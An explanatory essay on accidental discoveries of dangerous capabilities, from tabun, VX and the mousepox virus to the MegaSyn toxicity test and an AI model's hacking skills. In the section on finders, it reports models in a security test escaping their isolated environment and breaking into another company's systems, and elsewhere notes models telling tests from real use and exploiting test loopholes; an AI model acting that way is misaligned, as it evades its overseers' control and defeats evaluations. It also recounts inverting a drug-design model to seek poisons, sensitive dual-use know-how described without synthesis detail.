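# Accidental Discovery of Dangerous Capabilities in AI Research, and What a Lab Should Do Next

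## What counts as an accidental discovery of a dangerous capability

Researchers accidentally discover a dangerous capability when they get a result that could help someone severely harm many people, and they either were not looking for it or expected something far milder. The result may be a poison, a virus, a way to break encryption, or an AI model that is much better at attacking computers than its developers predicted. Chemists have made such discoveries since at least the 1930s, and biologists have made them too. AI developers now make them as well, partly because AI tools speed up chemistry and biology, and partly because AI models gain skills that nobody planned.

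"Dangerous capability" here means the ability of a model, method or substance to enable severe harm to many people if somebody chooses to use it that way. A chemical in a household steriliser killed babies and pregnant women in South Korea, but that case falls outside the definition because the harm came from ordinary use of the product, and the remedy is to withdraw it.

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By this definition, a model's impressive score on a biology exam shows a dangerous capability only if a lack of exam knowledge was holding would-be attackers back.

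### How researchers come upon such results

In the oldest kind of accidental discovery, researchers produce something dangerous while pursuing a different goal. Gerhard Schrader, a German chemist looking for insecticides, developed the nerve agent tabun in 1936 (*Chemical, Physical, and Toxicological Properties of V-Agents*, 2023). Australian biologists trying to make mice infertile later produced a lethal mousepox virus. *Prediction of chemical warfare agents based on cholinergic array type meta-predictors* (2022) lists two ways chemists might now invent a warfare agent unintentionally: ordinary synthesis of related compounds, and the chemistry of medicines and illegal drugs.

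Sometimes researchers test for misuse on purpose and the result startles them. A small drug-design company redirected its molecule-generating model, MegaSyn, towards toxicity for a conference talk, and within hours the model had generated thousands of candidate poisons, including known nerve agents. The conference was part of a Swiss series on arms control. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022) notes that an invitation to the series often prompts speakers to think about how their own work could do harm.

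That discovery was accidental only in a loose sense. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment in deliberately optimising for harm. Only the degree of its success was accidental. It belongs with the other cases because the team, like Schrader, ended up with something much worse than it had prepared for.

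In the newest kind of case, a general-purpose AI model acquires a harmful skill that nobody trained it for. Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this skill was a side effect of general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

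Discoveries of attack skills are also only partly accidental, because developers test their models for these skills and expect them to turn up sooner or later. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a British government assessment, found a step up over earlier models, but in a field that was already improving fast. The size and timing of the jump are what surprise people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis with guidance from over 100 experts, say that even developers often struggle to predict how and why models gain new capabilities.

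These origins affect what a lab could have done beforehand. A team planning a misuse test has an obvious chance to ask whether to run it, while a chemist working on insecticides doesn't, because nothing about the plan looks dangerous. An AI developer falls between the two because it usually cannot identify a training step to leave out but can schedule tests after every training run.

The kind of discovery also affects how soon anyone notices the danger. Misuse testers notice at once because they are looking for it. A harmful by-product may go unrecognised until somebody falls ill. A model's skill can also go unnoticed, and a customer may be the first to discover it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could escape detection before release.

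### An output, a method or a model

What a lab should do next depends a great deal on what kind of thing it is holding.

An output is a single item, such as a molecule, a genetic sequence or a software flaw. A lab can restrict access to the file or destroy it. Knowing about the item is often enough for a defender to act. For example, a software maintainer can fix the flaw, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse orders for the sequence. Once most users have installed the fix, the flaw is of little use to an attacker. This works better for software than for chemistry, because there is no equivalent of a patch for a nerve agent.

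Destroying the outputs of a dangerous method does little about the method itself, which can produce many more. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of drug-design techniques, discusses the MegaSyn test and attributes the hazard to how easily the team turned a medical search into a harmful one. Nobody made or tested the molecules, so nobody knows how toxic they are, but the hazard would remain even if every one proved harmless. Banning the listed molecules would therefore miss most of the problem. The lab has to control how much detail about the method goes into the paper, the talk and the shared code. Outside the lab, the useful defences are those that work against a whole class of products, such as checks on customers who order unusual chemicals.

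A model is harder to assess and contain than a chemical sample. A chemist knows roughly what is in a vial, but the developer of a new general-purpose model has seen only its answers to the questions people happened to ask. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in a file. Anyone with a copy can run the model without understanding how it works, and can ask it for things the lab never thought to request. The developer can respond by guarding the file, limiting who may query the model and monitoring what they ask, and can adjust these measures while it holds the only copy. If it releases the model as an open-weight model, by publishing the weights for download, later restrictions will not affect the copies people already have.

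One project can easily leave a lab with a dangerous result, a method for producing it and a tool that carries out the method. The MegaSyn team had a list of molecules, a way of steering the search and the software that ran it. Deleting only the list would have changed very little, even if it felt responsible.

### Dual use, information hazards and uplift

A dual-use result is one that people can use for both beneficial and harmful ends. (US export rules use the term more narrowly, for goods with both commercial and military applications.) Often both uses rely on the same ability. A model that predicts toxicity helps chemists avoid poisons, but it would also help someone look for them. Carlini and colleagues say the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at repairing software flaws also made it better at exploiting them. A lab can rarely remove the harmful use and keep the beneficial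 one. The label alone is little help in judging whether a result is dangerous, because a chemistry textbook is also dual-use.

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Because potential spread counts, the hazard exists even while the result is still on the lab's own server. A mistaken result falls outside the definition, which is one reason for a lab to check its finding before raising an alarm.

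Bostrom goes on to separate several forms of the hazard, and the differences matter when a lab decides what it can safely mention:

- A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard needs no specifics. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to build a bomb, which may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. Merely showing that something is possible can be enough.
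- An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that is already public. An attacker faces an enormous number of ways to do harm, and a pointer shortens the search.

Leaving out the details addresses the data hazard but may leave the idea hazard untouched. Pointing out that the information was already on the internet is a weaker defence than it sounds. But clumsy suppression also creates a risk, because it shows an adversary that the secret is worth having. Bostrom set out only to catalogue such harms, not to weigh them against the benefits of openness. Calling something an information hazard means that publishing it risks harm, but the benefit might still outweigh that risk.

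Uplift is how much a result adds to what a would-be attacker could already do. It is the most useful of these ideas for deciding how worried to be. The guide from CSIS compares an attacker's progress to climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible. Every attacker starts with some of the rungs. A state already has most of them, in the form of money, experts and laboratories, while a lone amateur has hardly any. A new capability adds a few rungs, and the level of concern depends on how many are still missing afterwards.

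Researchers measure this with an uplift study, which compares people doing a task with an AI model to people doing it with some baseline, such as internet access alone. The result can depend on whether the task is to write a plan or to carry one out. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds are not probabilities, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% in the AI group.) But a trial in which 153 participants did physical laboratory work found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a multi-stage task. That trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the newest models, and it was too small to rule out a modest effect.

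Uplift also depends on who is being helped. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026), a paper on keeping AI models from designing new poisons, sorts potential attackers by resources:

- Low-resource actors are laypeople with no grasp of machine learning or chemical synthesis, and only what they can buy in shops.
- Moderate-resource actors are committed individuals or small groups with some knowledge and equipment, like the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.
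- High-resource actors are states or their equivalent, with recruited experts and years to spend.

A state may be able to rebuild a withheld dataset or model, so a lab's secrecy is less effective against it. A layperson may gain nothing from a list of molecules they cannot make. Actors between these two arguably have the most to gain from a chemical result. Software is different because there is nothing physical to make. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning. That is striking uplift, although engineers at an AI company know much more about software than laypeople do.

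### The finder and the defenders

The finder is the person, team or AI system that first has the dangerous result. The definition includes AI systems because they can now make such discoveries themselves. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing an internal security test had exploited a previously unknown software flaw, escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. The models were using their discovery before any person had considered how to respond to it.

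A defender is anyone who can reduce the harm. For a software flaw, this is the people who maintain the program. For a pathogen, it might be a health agency or a company that makes DNA to order. For a dangerous AI model, the main defender is often the developer, so one company can be both finder and defender.

A lab that makes such a discovery at first knows more about the result than anybody else, because nobody else has seen it, but it may know very little about weapons or security. "We are not trained to consider it," the MegaSyn researchers wrote of misuse. *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Evans, 2022) quotes them but argues that better training will not be enough, because whether anyone in a lab asks about misuse depends as much on institutional culture, economics and politics as on the science. Sean Ekins, chief executive of the company behind MegaSyn, puts more hope in training, which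 is among the ten recommendations in his later slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. I think Evans has the stronger argument, at least for companies, because a trained employee still needs an employer who will pay for the delay that asking about misuse can cause.

The finder also has reasons to publish. Papers advance careers, and a startling one brings attention to a small company. Ekins records that companies, institutes and US government bodies got in touch afterwards about collaborations and business ideas. Bostrom describes a simpler temptation, which is that anyone with a good idea wants to share it. Ekins and his co-authors withheld some details of their MegaSyn work, and a Swiss government laboratory approved their text before they submitted it, but the journal's editor and reviewers cut more. In the later slides, Ekins credits publication with getting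 more people to engage with dual use, but still asks of it, "should it have even happened?"

A finder can be eager to tell its peers about a result but reluctant to report it to a government. A company may fear that officials will leak its trade secrets, or that the report will attract regulators' attention. Asking an expert whether the result is dangerous is difficult too, because the expert has to see it, and each additional person who sees it could pass it on.

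### The tasks that follow

A lab in this position has to judge whether the result is really dangerous, stop the work and limit access to it, settle who decides what happens next, notify the authorities, warn the defenders, choose what to publish, and prepare for the next discovery. It has to limit access before it finishes judging the danger, because it can lift a restriction later but cannot take back a leak.

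## Nerve agents and a lethal mousepox virus: what earlier discoverers did

When the chemist Gerhard Schrader developed tabun, German law already specified whom he had to tell. Within six years, the German army had a factory making the nerve agent by the ton. British chemists who found the forerunners of another nerve agent, VX, in the 1950s also told their government, with a similar outcome. An Australian team that made a lethal mousepox virus in 1998 consulted officials before publishing, and critics accused it of showing terrorists how to make a lethal virus.

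### Tabun and sarin

In 1934 the German chemical company IG Farben put Schrader in charge of a search for new insecticides. Because insecticides have to be poisonous, a toxic result was not a warning sign. When a company laboratory found that one early compound also harmed warm-blooded animals, Schrader took it as encouragement to keep studying similar compounds, according to a 1971 history of chemical and biological warfare by SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. He soon moved on to organophosphates, a class that includes both pesticides and the nerve agents, which kill by disrupting the signals that nerves send to muscles. Schrader first made tabun on 23 December 1936.

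The chemists learned how toxic the nerve agent was when it made them ill. *WWII history Hitler and Chemical Weapons* (2017), which draws on Jonathan Tucker's book *War of Nerves*, reports that Schrader suffered loss of vision and shortness of breath. López-Muñoz, Álamo and colleagues (2008), in *The development of neurotoxic agents as chemical weapons*, also describe how an accidental contamination of laboratory staff revealed the danger.

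A 1935 decree required Germans to report inventions with possible military significance to the Ministry of War. In May 1937, about five months after Schrader first made tabun, a sample went to the army's weapons office. Accounts differ over who contacted the army. Jeffrey Lockwood, who wrote a book on insects as weapons, says Schrader did. Pruitt (2017), in *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas During WWII*, says IG Farben did. Either way, keeping the discovery quiet would have broken the law. Historians will probably never learn whether anyone at the company argued for doing so. Schmaltz (2017), in *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany*, says companies and military agencies systematically destroyed their chemical weapons records from the autumn of 1944.

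The army saw the value of tabun at once. Lockwood describes a demonstration in Berlin at which a tiny dose on the skin killed a dog or a monkey within 15 minutes. The authorities made the patent applications secret, and the military gave Schrader a well-equipped new laboratory to continue studying organophosphates. In 1938 he found sarin, which was ten times as toxic as tabun in army tests. The discovery of sarin is hard to call an accident in the same sense, because by then Schrader and his sponsors knew how toxic this class of compound could be.

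A full-scale tabun factory at Dyhernfurth in Silesia ran from April 1942 until early 1945 and made about 12,000 tons, by SIPRI's account. Those in charge forced concentration camp inmates to work there with too little protection. Germany never used tabun in battle, but Schmaltz reports that accidents at the factory, some of them fatal, were frequent even among the German workers.

People still disagree about why Germany held back. Pruitt gives more weight to fear of retaliation than to the popular explanation that Hitler, whom British gas had injured in the First World War, was unwilling to use it on soldiers. Pruitt finds little solid evidence for the popular explanation. The University of Bristol's *Tabun* quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, as saying after the war that sensible army people thought gas warfare "utterly insane" given American air superiority. Neither explanation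 involves a precaution by Schrader or IG Farben, who had no control over what the army did with the sample once it had gone to Berlin.

Germany also kept the secret well. SIPRI reports that British and American laboratories examined various organophosphates during the war without finding the nerve agents, so those responsible for protecting Allied troops did not know what they might face. After Germany's defeat, every country that wanted to stay prepared for chemical warfare hurried to study the new agents, and the United States made on the order of tens of thousands of tons of sarin. Iraq used tabun against Iran in the 1980s, half a century after Schrader's search for a better insecticide.

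### From a British insecticide to VX

After the war, chemical companies again took up Schrader's compounds to make pesticides. In 1952 and 1953, at least three firms found a new group of organophosphates that were very good at killing insects and mites, then fought over the patents. The version from the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) was called Amiton. Ranajit Ghosh, an ICI chemist, later made closely related compounds that were even more poisonous to warm-blooded animals.

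ICI sold Amiton to farmers. In 1954 Porton Down, the British government's chemical warfare establishment, learned of related compounds, began studying them as possible weapons and notified its American counterpart at the same time. SIPRI judges that these compounds "clearly had no commercial future" because of their toxicity. If so, ICI gave up very little by telling the government about them. A company with a profitable product at stake might have been slower to do so.

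ICI later withdrew Amiton because it was dangerously toxic to people, especially through the skin. SIPRI says it went on sale around 1954, while a letter printed in Hansard (1994), the British Parliament's record, dates its sale to the later 1950s. Graham Pearson, the head of Britain's chemical defence establishment, wrote the letter to a peer who had asked why Amiton was made at Nancekuke, a government chemical defence plant, under a military code name. Pearson said Nancekuke had made it for ICI between 1955 and 1958 as an ordinary commercial job. He denied that the work was part of nerve gas research or that Amiton went by the code name.

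Pearson attributed the contract to spare capacity at Nancekuke after Britain decided in the late 1950s to abandon offensive chemical weapons. This explanation fits poorly with a contract that began in 1955. Even on his account, ICI hired a plant with nerve agent experience to make a product for farmers, which might have prompted someone to ask whether farmers should be handling it.

The Americans had chosen one of the new compounds, VX, for large-scale manufacture by 1958. Full production began in April 1961 and apparently continued until 1968, and SIPRI estimated the stockpile at some tens of thousands of tons. Discover's *VX Nerve Agent*, drawing on the historian Ulf Schmidt, reports that the first human trial, at Porton Down in 1958, was unauthorised. In March 1968 VX escaped from an army proving ground in Utah and killed more than 3,000 sheep according to American Scientist's *Nerve Agents*,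 or 6,000 according to Discover. In the 1990s the Aum Shinrikyo cult tried to kill three people with VX and succeeded in killing one.

According to SIPRI, companies in some countries passed toxic compounds to government weapons laboratories under formal or informal arrangements, without a decree like Germany's. In the United States, Edgewood Arsenal, the army's chemical weapons centre, screened about 10,000 industrial compounds a year for agents that would incapacitate people. Participating companies routinely told the military about new compounds, and SIPRI suspected that they did so because they got toxicity tests done cheaply.

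### The mousepox experiment

Every four years or so the mouse population of Australia explodes, and each plague costs the grain industry about $75 million. Ron Jackson, a virologist at a pest control research centre in Canberra, and Ian Ramshaw, an immunologist at the Australian National University, wanted a virus that would spread among mice and make the females infertile. *Designer Bugs* (Cohen, 2002) gives the fullest account of their work. They altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox that does not harm people, to carry a protein from mouse eggs, so that an infected female's immune system would attack her eggs. An early version sterilised 70% of the females in one strain of mice but failed in two others.

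One of the two was a strain that naturally resists mousepox. The team suspected that these mice were destroying the virus before it could deliver the protein, so the researchers added another gene to the virus to adjust the mice's immune response. On 21 January 1998 they injected ten mice, which should have survived even the deadliest known mousepox. All ten were dead by the end of the month. Jackson and his colleagues immediately saw what a similar change might do to smallpox.

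They then tested whether vaccination would protect the mice. By November they had found that the altered virus killed 60% of the vaccinated animals. "What have we created here?" Ramshaw said. Published figures conflict. Nowak, in *Killer virus*, the *New Scientist* article that broke the story, says the vaccine worked in only half the mice. *Dual-use decision making* says the virus killed every vaccinated mouse and 60% of the genetically resistant ones. Cohen's figure of 60% for vaccinated mice is probably the safest, because Cohen's account includes dates and the researchers' own recollections. It is also close to Nowak's figure.

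The first result was an accident, but the team vaccinated those mice deliberately, already understanding what the virus might mean for smallpox. This second test produced the project's most alarming finding, which was also the most useful one for anybody planning a defence against smallpox, because that defence rests on vaccination. Any lab that accidentally discovers something dangerous will face a similar choice about whether to run an experiment that shows how bad the result is but can also make it worse.

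Two committees had reviewed the plan beforehand, one at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and one advising the government on genetic engineering. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* says the researchers had pointed out that a lethal, immune-suppressing virus was possible, though unlikely. Jackson recalls that neither committee raised anything beyond routine precautions for keeping a virus inside the laboratory. Those precautions worked, but they did not address the danger of people knowing the result.

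After the result, the team consulted colleagues and two leading experts on smallpox, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress it. The head of CSIRO contacted the Australian government, and Nowak reports that the researchers also consulted the Department of Defence before submitting the paper. The government did not object, because it found no breach of the treaty that bans biological weapons. That test was easy to pass because, as the Federation points out, the treaty forbids only work without a peaceful or defensive justification, and controlling mice is plainly peaceful.

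The team took a long time to publish by scientific standards. It showed its results on a poster at a meeting in Montpellier in September 2000, according to the blog emptywheel. The *Journal of Virology* published the paper in February 2001, three years after the first mice died and a little over two years after the vaccine result.

### How people judged the decision to publish

The public heard about the virus a month before the paper appeared. Ramshaw had mentioned it to *New Scientist* during an interview about something else, and the magazine prepared a story. According to East Bay Express' *Publish and Perish?*, the team tried to raise the alarm responsibly with a press release that warned of the implications for biological warfare and called for stronger treaties, which was almost unheard of at the time. But Jackson felt that *New Scientist* had sensationalised the work. The Federation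 of American Scientists reports that some scientists said the paper showed bioterrorists how to defeat smallpox vaccines. Interest grew again after somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists that autumn. CSIRO stopped giving interviews and eventually ended the project before it was complete.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the dispute over the mousepox experiment. Some critics held that information about manipulating smallpox, which kills 30% of those it infects, could only endanger society. Other scientists at the team's institution argued that the result had been predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment.

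Jackson defended the paper as a warning that other researchers needed, since "it is not too difficult to create severe organisms." The Australian government similarly reasoned that another group might add a gene of this kind to a contagious virus without realising what could happen. Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist who had led a study of engineered weapons for the US government, told Cohen that he was "enormously relieved" to have a real example to get people's attention. Other defenders credited the paper with showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and with prompting work on drugs against smallpox.

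Jackson also noted that four earlier papers had described a similar effect in a related virus. This is a good reason to think that the new paper revealed less than the headlines implied, but it also supports the critics who said that the team should have seen the result coming. Discoverers who argue that a result was already known make it harder to explain why it surprised them.

Lewis and colleagues think publication needed a stronger justification than usual, because the worst case, a release of smallpox that vaccines could not stop, would threaten civilisation. That seems right, and "no breach of the treaty" is far from sufficient. The case for a warning is stronger, but laboratories that engineer viruses could have been warned without a full paper in an open journal. However, defenders need to check such a warning, which would have been hard without the published details. Publication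 allowed a defender to study the threat, but it also led to a virus deadlier than the original. In 2003 Mark Buller, a virologist at Saint Louis University, made a similar virus for biodefence research, and it killed all of the vaccinated mice. The Los Angeles Times' *Creation of a Deadly Virus Sets Off Furor* reports that he received hate mail.

### Can telling a government create a weapon?

Tabun and VX suggest that reporting a dangerous discovery to the military can lead to a weapon. Schrader's employer wanted an insecticide, and ICI had no commercial use for the most poisonous compounds, so without the military both discoveries might have gone undeveloped. A finder could reasonably conclude that keeping quiet is safest.

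Silence about VX would probably have achieved little. SIPRI reports that Schrader's new team at Bayer and chemists at Sweden's chemical warfare laboratories made closely related compounds within a year or two of Ghosh, and a Soviet team was studying relatives of Amiton by about 1955. Rival firms would have had to agree on secrecy in the middle of a patent fight to keep the compounds from every government. The physicist Leo Szilard once urged his colleagues to make such an agreement about nuclear fission. The report to Berlin about tabun, however, may well have brought nerve agents into the world years early, because Allied chemists worked on the same class of compound throughout the war and missed it. But Schrader, who found tabun, was also the discoverer least free to stay silent.

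The mousepox team also told a defence department about its result, and no known weapon came of it. One difference is that Nazi Germany was rearming, whereas Australia had joined the treaty against biological weapons. The finders also supplied different things. The German army received a sample, a live demonstration and the inventor's continuing services. As far as the accounts show, the mousepox team asked the Australian officials whether to publish, much as the MegaSyn team asked the Swiss government laboratory. A finder can tell officials what a result makes possible and hold back the sample, the file or the model until they explain why they need it.

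Choosing an office whose job is protection also helps, but this is less reliable than it sounds. Porton Down studied the new compounds as weapons in 1954. Forty years later, it described its role as protecting British forces against chemical attack. An agency needs to understand a poison to defend against it, and a change of policy can put that knowledge to another use.

A chemist who found a new nerve agent today would face less of this risk than Schrader did, at least in a country that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons and lists Amiton among the chemicals it controls. An AI lab that finds its model is dangerously good at hacking may face more of this risk than that chemist, because no comparable treaty stops a government from using the model, or an unknown software flaw, to break into other countries' computers. Unlike Schrader, though, the lab can warn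 the people who maintain the software at the same time as it tells the government, so that they can start on a fix.

### What a lab today can learn from mousepox

The Australian team could wait three years because nobody else seems to have been about to announce the same thing. A lab with a surprising AI model cannot count on that, because other developers are pursuing the same general improvements that made Claude Mythos Preview good at attacking computers, and a competitor may reach the same point within months. The long wait also did little for defence, if the paper's defenders are right that publication prompted the work on drugs. Delay is most useful when someone spends it building a protection, which requires the finder to tell somebody who can build one.

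Cutting the technical details from the mousepox paper would not have hidden its central idea, which a specialist could have understood from a single sentence. A passing remark to a journalist started the uproar. The researchers had in effect decided to disclose by the time they presented the poster in Montpellier, five months before the paper. AI labs are better placed in one respect, because announcing that a model can find software flaws does not show an attacker where the flaws are, though it does show rival developers what is achievable. A lab still has to settle what it will say before anyone gives a talk or an interview, because a journal reviews the final manuscript too late.

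The team also had official approval at every stage, but this made little difference to how people judged them. The Federation of American Scientists asks whether that approval cleared Jackson and Ramshaw of responsibility. It is hard to see how it could, because one set of officials looked at whether the virus might escape and another at whether the work broke a treaty. Neither question covers what a hostile reader could do with the paper. An AI company could make the same mistake by checking a new model against the list of dangers in its safety policy and treating a pass as permission to release it.

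The most discouraging part of the story is that researchers had an incentive to keep quiet. Jackson and Ramshaw consulted widely, warned the public and lost their project. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of other researchers who got a surprising and possibly hazardous result, threw out their virus stocks and never published. If the stories are true, those researchers avoided the hate mail and the headlines, but nobody else learned to avoid the same experiment.

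## The drug-design model that proposed nerve agents

In March 2022 four researchers reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that a drug-design model had generated the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many unfamiliar molecules that might be even deadlier. Two of them, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company of about a dozen people in Raleigh, North Carolina, that looks for treatments for rare diseases. The others were Filippa Lentzos, a social scientist at King's College London who studies biological threats, and Cédric Invernizzi, an arms control expert at Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Unlike Schrader or the mousepox team, they never made the dangerous substances and had only a computer file of the model's designs.

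### How the model works

MegaSyn, the company's model, combines two kinds of software. One is a predictor that learns from past tests of many molecules which features tend to go with toxicity. It can then estimate how toxic a new molecule would be before anyone makes it. Other predictors estimate useful properties, such as whether a molecule will act on the part of the body involved in a disease.

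The second kind is a generator, which has learned how molecules fit together from a large collection of mostly drug-like ones. Urbina told The Verge that without guidance it produces more or less random new molecules. The company therefore adds a scoring rule. The predictors estimate the properties of each molecule the generator produces, the rule turns those estimates into a score, and the generator shifts towards producing molecules like those that scored well.

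Normally the rule rewards activity against the disease and penalises toxicity. For the misuse test, Urbina made the rule reward predicted toxicity as well, and the team steered the search towards compounds like VX. This took "a couple of copy-and-paste changes", Urbina says in Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022). The software was still doing the same kind of search.

The company had already used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as VX, because such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Urbina found it surreal how closely the output resembled his everyday work.

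### What the run produced

Urbina left the program running overnight. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold. The two men looked up some of the highest scorers in public chemistry databases and found VX and several other known chemical weapons. The training data contained none of these nerve agents.

Many of the new molecules were predicted to be more toxic than VX, with a lower LD50, the dose that kills half of the test animals. Ekins had expected a few molecules that looked like VX, but there were thousands, some predicted to be orders of magnitude more potent.

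Later accounts often make the result sound stronger than it was. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) describes 40,000 new possible weapons and calls them "blueprints". Some of the molecules were not new, the team never reported that all 40,000 were deadlier than VX, and a drawing of a molecule does not include instructions for making it. The developers had directed the search towards compounds like VX, although Lawfare describes them as starting from scratch. Finding VX this way is less remarkable than a model finding it unaided would be.

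### A planned test with an unplanned result

The company was deliberately testing how its technology could be misused when it generated the molecules. The other common mistake is to say that it stumbled on them while looking for medicines. *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (Ekins, 2024), a slide presentation for a US government seminar, reproduces the email that began the work. On 27 August 2021, about two weeks before the Swiss conference, Ekins asked Urbina for examples of how their technology could be misused and suggested trying VX. Neither spent long on it, and Ekins told Radiolab that they "were running out of time."

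Ekins picked VX because the company already had a project on nerve agents. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Department of Defense, was paying it to model how the human body processes them and related pesticides. This makes the team's surprise harder to understand. They wrote that it had never occurred to them that their molecule generator could be misused, and that even their earlier work on Ebola and neurotoxins had not alarmed them. The oversight fits Evans's argument that institutions shape which questions scientists ask. The agency wanted to know about metabolism, the company wanted to find drugs, and probably nobody was responsible for asking about misuse.

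The team had not expected its everyday tool to be able to do this, or to do it so easily. Urbina told The Verge that a capable programmer could probably build something similar in a weekend.

### From the first results to publication

Ekins did not sleep after seeing the list, and both men thought about deleting it and pretending nothing had happened. They decided not to narrow the list with further computation or test any of the molecules. Ekins's email had suggested scoring the molecules for how easily chemists could make them, but the team never did. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that this instinct was "exactly right", because once the researchers could show that the threat existed, they had an obligation not to push further. Stopping there may have been the best decision in the episode. The talk did not need a shortlist of molecules that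 someone could make, and such a list would have been far more useful to an attacker than the full 40,000.

Ekins presented the work in September 2021 at the conference, which was closed to the public and held online. WRAL TechWire quotes him as saying that "you could almost hear a pin drop". Lentzos and Invernizzi began working with the company after the talk, and the four wrote a paper that left out details of the method. According to Ekins's slides on dual use, Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the text before submission, the journal's referees could see the withheld details because they needed them to judge the work, and the editor and referees then made further cuts.

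Spiez had plenty of expertise in chemical weapons but was not independent of the paper. It had helped to organise the conference, and it employed Invernizzi, although he contributed to the paper in a personal capacity. Editors and referees with no stake in the paper may have been readier to cut it.

Publication took five months, and the journal released the paper before telling the authors, which Ekins describes as accidental. The authors had spent months taking care over what the paper would reveal, but they did not control when it came out. They could not, for instance, have warned a government on the morning of publication.

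The White House got in touch that same month. Ekins and Urbina briefed staff from its science office and the National Security Council by video. Ekins suspected that the officials were worried about "kind of crazy people" who would release everything. The officials asked whether the information was locked away, then asked for the data, and Ekins refused. He told Radiolab that they accepted his refusal and that he had also turned down scientists who wanted the list.

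The FBI called as well, and WRAL TechWire reports meetings with the CIA and the Defense and State Departments. In June Ekins spoke to the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, invited him to a workshop in The Hague the same month.

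Ekins told a government what was possible but refused to hand over the list, whereas IG Farben had handed over a sample of tabun. The refusal had a drawback, because a defensive laboratory might have used the list to check whether detectors and treatments would work against unfamiliar agents. It probably did not keep much from the United States, which has its own chemists and computers and could run a similar search. But it limited the number of copies that a thief or a careless employee could spread.

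### What happened to the list and the model

The researchers wrote that they could easily erase the molecules but could not delete the knowledge of how to recreate them. They kept the list. In September 2022 Radiolab reported that it was on Urbina's computer, encrypted and disconnected from the internet. *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (Suuberg, 2022) also relays that the results were "under lock and key". The researchers planned to keep the list there because it might help with the response if somebody else recreated the work and began making the molecules.

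That is a fairly weak reason to keep the list. The company could produce a similar one in one night, so deleting it would have meant a delay of a few hours in an emergency. But a new run might not produce exactly the same molecules, and the list is encrypted on an offline machine, so it is unlikely to be stolen.

The company also kept MegaSyn. The authors promised to restrict any version that outsiders could use, or to offer it only through an interface that accepts requests without releasing the software. In July 2024 Ekins was still presenting the company as one that licensed its tools for generating and evaluating molecules. Licensing to known customers is much easier to control than posting the software online, and withdrawing MegaSyn would not have removed the similar free software that already existed. The company does not seem to have lost its product because of the discovery, so it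 could be open about the danger more easily than a firm whose best-selling model had just failed a safety test.

### Were the molecules really that dangerous?

Nobody tested the molecules the model proposed, so nobody knows how many are as toxic as predicted. Urbina acknowledged to The Verge that the list would include false positives. The Japan Times (2022) objected that computers could not yet predict how a new molecule would behave inside a human body, and that finding out still took trial and error.

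The predictor was trained mainly on toxicity records for pesticides, environmental toxins and drugs, and the paper's own analysis placed the new molecules well outside that range. Predictors are usually least reliable on molecules unlike those in their training data, a problem that a drug-design modeller also raised in a comment on the forum LessWrong. The search method also makes the highest toxicity scores the least trustworthy, because a generator that selects for high scores will also collect molecules whose toxicity the predictor overestimates.

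The model's proposals included VX and other real weapons, which is some evidence that its scores reflected actual toxicity. The evidence is weaker because the team steered the model towards compounds like VX. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* adds indirect support by showing that a model can still extrapolate to sensitive examples after they are removed from its training data. However, its test on real molecules concerned how readily a substance dissolves in fat, so it provides little evidence of how accurately a model can rank poisons.

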